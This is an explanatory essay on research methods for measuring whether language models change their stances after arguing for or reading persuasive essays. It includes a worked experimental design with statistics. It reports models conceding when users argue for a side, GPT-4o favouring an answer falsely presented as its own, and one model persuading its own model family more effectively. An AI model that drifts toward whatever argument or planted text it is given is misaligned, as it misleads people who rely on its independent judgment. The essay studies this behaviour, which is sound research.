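Researchers have to measure the baseline before anyone assigns a side, because preparing to argue can change the opinion they want to record. The best evidence for this comes from people. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. One motion was that the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and about an hour to debate.

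The surveys asked how likely certain facts were to be true, such as a poll result that would help one side. Debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in *other* rooms, which measures their confidence in the position, not in themselves. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more the debaters assigned to support the motion favoured it than their opponents did.

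| Time of survey | Facts that support the motion | Chance that its supporters win elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Before assignment | 0.1 | not asked |
| After preparation, before the debate | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| After the debate | 5.1 | 7.9 |

The debaters' beliefs had therefore moved apart before anyone gave a speech. The debate itself produced no clear further change in either direction. A researcher who used the second survey as the baseline would have concluded that taking part did not change the debaters' beliefs.

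The effect on factual beliefs was still about 4 points on the second day, and raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 to 50 euros did not clearly reduce it. Guessing what the researchers wanted doesn't seem to explain it either. About 19% of those who answered a question about the study's purpose guessed the main hypothesis, and the *Online Appendix for "Self-Persuasion"* (2022) shows a gap of 6.9 points when they are excluded. But a third measure, in which debaters divided money between charities, showed no significant gap before the debate.

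In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, debaters never answered the same factual question in both the baseline and pre-debate surveys, so they couldn't repeat their earlier answers. But this makes a change in a person's answers between surveys weak evidence that their beliefs changed, because one set of facts may be more believable than the other. The researchers therefore compared the two sides' answers to the same questions at the same time, which is a fair comparison because debaters were randomly assigned to sides.

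Lehr and colleagues' experiment comes closest to answering whether models also adopt the side they prepare to argue. After GPT-4o wrote an essay praising Putin, as instructed, it rated him 0.95 standard deviations higher than after an essay on statistics. After an assigned essay criticising him, it rated him 0.81 standard deviations lower. The researchers had told it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. This resembles the debaters' shift after preparation, but it doesn't show that assigning a side is enough to shift a model's ratings, because the model had already written a complete essay. The experiment also used only one model and one topic.

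Lehr and colleagues attribute part of the effect to something like the human drive for consistency, mainly because offering the model a choice strengthened it. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that GPT-4o's ratings follow the tone of an essay whoever wrote it, so the model may just be reacting to the text. Lehr and colleagues respond in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that new data invalidate this evidence. Either explanation is a reason to record the baseline before the model writes anything. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by having some copies of the model write an essay and others read the same essay as someone else's work.

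The baseline should also come from a separate conversation, because a model that sees its earlier answer may stick to it. Wang and Koch tested this by telling models that they had previously given an answer that was not their preferred one. GPT-4o then favoured the planted answer over its own in 91% of trials, compared with 44% when the prompt attributed the answer to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI. Five newer models favoured the planted answer in only 12% to 42% of trials when it was presented as their own. A real earlier answer would presumably keep the model closer to its starting position and make the argument look weaker than it was.

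People remember their answers from one survey to the next, so Frantzi and colleagues placed their question about feminism among others about social media and climate change to make anchoring less likely. With a model, the researcher can start a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer. The later question has to follow the argument, but the researcher can leave its answer out of the rest of the conversation, as Tan and colleagues did.

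A separate baseline is needed because the model's first reply in the persuasive conversation may already reflect the user's argument. In the conversations run by Nogueira and colleagues, models often conceded in their first reply when users argued for a side.

### A worked design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether essays change one model's stance on moral and political questions, and whether firm stances change less than wavering ones.

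The researcher draws 120 questions from existing sets before seeing any of the model's answers. Each question names both options, such as "report the pupil" and "ignore the cheating", so a general tendency to say yes can't favour one side.

Each question appears in four forms, which combine two wordings with two option orders. For 30 of the questions, the model also answers in free text, and a coder labels the stance without knowing what the model has read. This shows whether the result depends on the forced-choice format.

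**Runs.** Every run is a new conversation at the same temperature.

| Arm | What the model sees | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The question alone | 20 |
| Control | An irrelevant text, then the question | 20 |
| Essay for A | An essay for the first option, then the question | 20 |
| Essay for B | An essay for the second option, then the question | 20 |

The baseline uses each form five times. The other arms have five different texts each, and the model reads each text once with every form. This takes 80 requests per question and 9,600 in total, not counting the free-text answers. Using five essays per side prevents one unusually good or bad essay from deciding the result.

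The essays should come from a model outside the tested model's family, or from two models of different families. *Jagged Judges* (2026) found that Claude Opus was better at changing the verdicts of its own model family than those of others, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions, while GPT-5.4 showed no consistent advantage with its own family. Someone who hasn't seen the assigned side should also check which side each essay supports. Nasim and Fay's campaigners did not always argue for their assigned position, especially when it conflicted with established evidence, and an essay that argues for the wrong side would look like a failed attempt at persuasion.

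**Analysis.** For the teacher question, the results might look like this:

| Arm | "Report" | "Ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 4 |
| Control | 15 | 5 |
| Essay for reporting | 18 | 2 |
| Essay for leniency | 9 | 11 |

Compared with the control, the essays for leniency moved the model 30 points and the essays for reporting moved it 15. In log-odds, the effects are 1.3 and 1.1, so most of the apparent difference between the essays is a ceiling effect. With 20 runs per arm, the margin of error on the 30-point effect is about ±29 points. One question can't support a conclusion, so the researcher has to average over all 120 questions.

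To do this in log-odds, the researcher can fit one model to all the answers from the last three arms:

$$\operatorname{logit} P_{ik} = \alpha_i + \beta_i x_k$$

Here $P_{ik}$ is the probability of option A on question $i$ in arm $k$, and $x_k$ is 1 after an essay for A, −1 after an essay for B and 0 in the control. The term $\alpha_i$ is the model's leaning on the question without an essay, and $\beta_i$ is the effect of the essays, which may vary between questions around a common average. This version assumes that essays for A and B are equally strong, but using a separate term for each side removes that assumption.

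The 2,400 answers in each arm are not 2,400 independent observations, because answers to the same question resemble one another. Wang and Koch dealt with this by resampling whole dilemmas. Researchers can do the same here by drawing 120 questions at random with replacement, recalculating the average effect, and repeating this 1,000 times to see how much it varies. If the true effects differ between questions by a standard deviation of 20 points, the average effect in this design has a standard error of at most about 2.3 points. Doubling the runs would reduce it to 2.1, while doubling the questions would reduce it to 1.6 for the same number of requests, so money for more requests is better spent on more questions.

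The researcher uses the baseline runs to sort the questions. A stance might count as firm if at least 18 of 20 answers fall on the same side, leaning if 13 to 17 do, and split otherwise. The researcher then calculates the effect within each group from the other three arms, leaving out the baseline runs. That way, if a question lands in the firm group because of a chance run of same-side answers, that chance result can't be mistaken for persuasion later.

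The researcher should publish the counts for every question, form and arm, including refusals, which may become rarer once the prompt contains an argument. They should also publish the exact model version, the temperature, and all the essays and irrelevant texts. They should give the main result in both percentage points and log-odds, for all 120 questions and for each group. If they dropped any questions, they should list them and state whether the result changes when those questions are included.

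If the model argues in a debate instead of reading an essay, the researcher can ask the same question in copies of the transcript after assigning the model a side, after its opening statement, and after the debate ends. For each question, the model should defend one side in a randomly chosen half of the debates and the other side in the rest. Comparing the two halves at each point would show whether the model's stance moves as the debaters' beliefs did, and whether being assigned a side is enough to move it.
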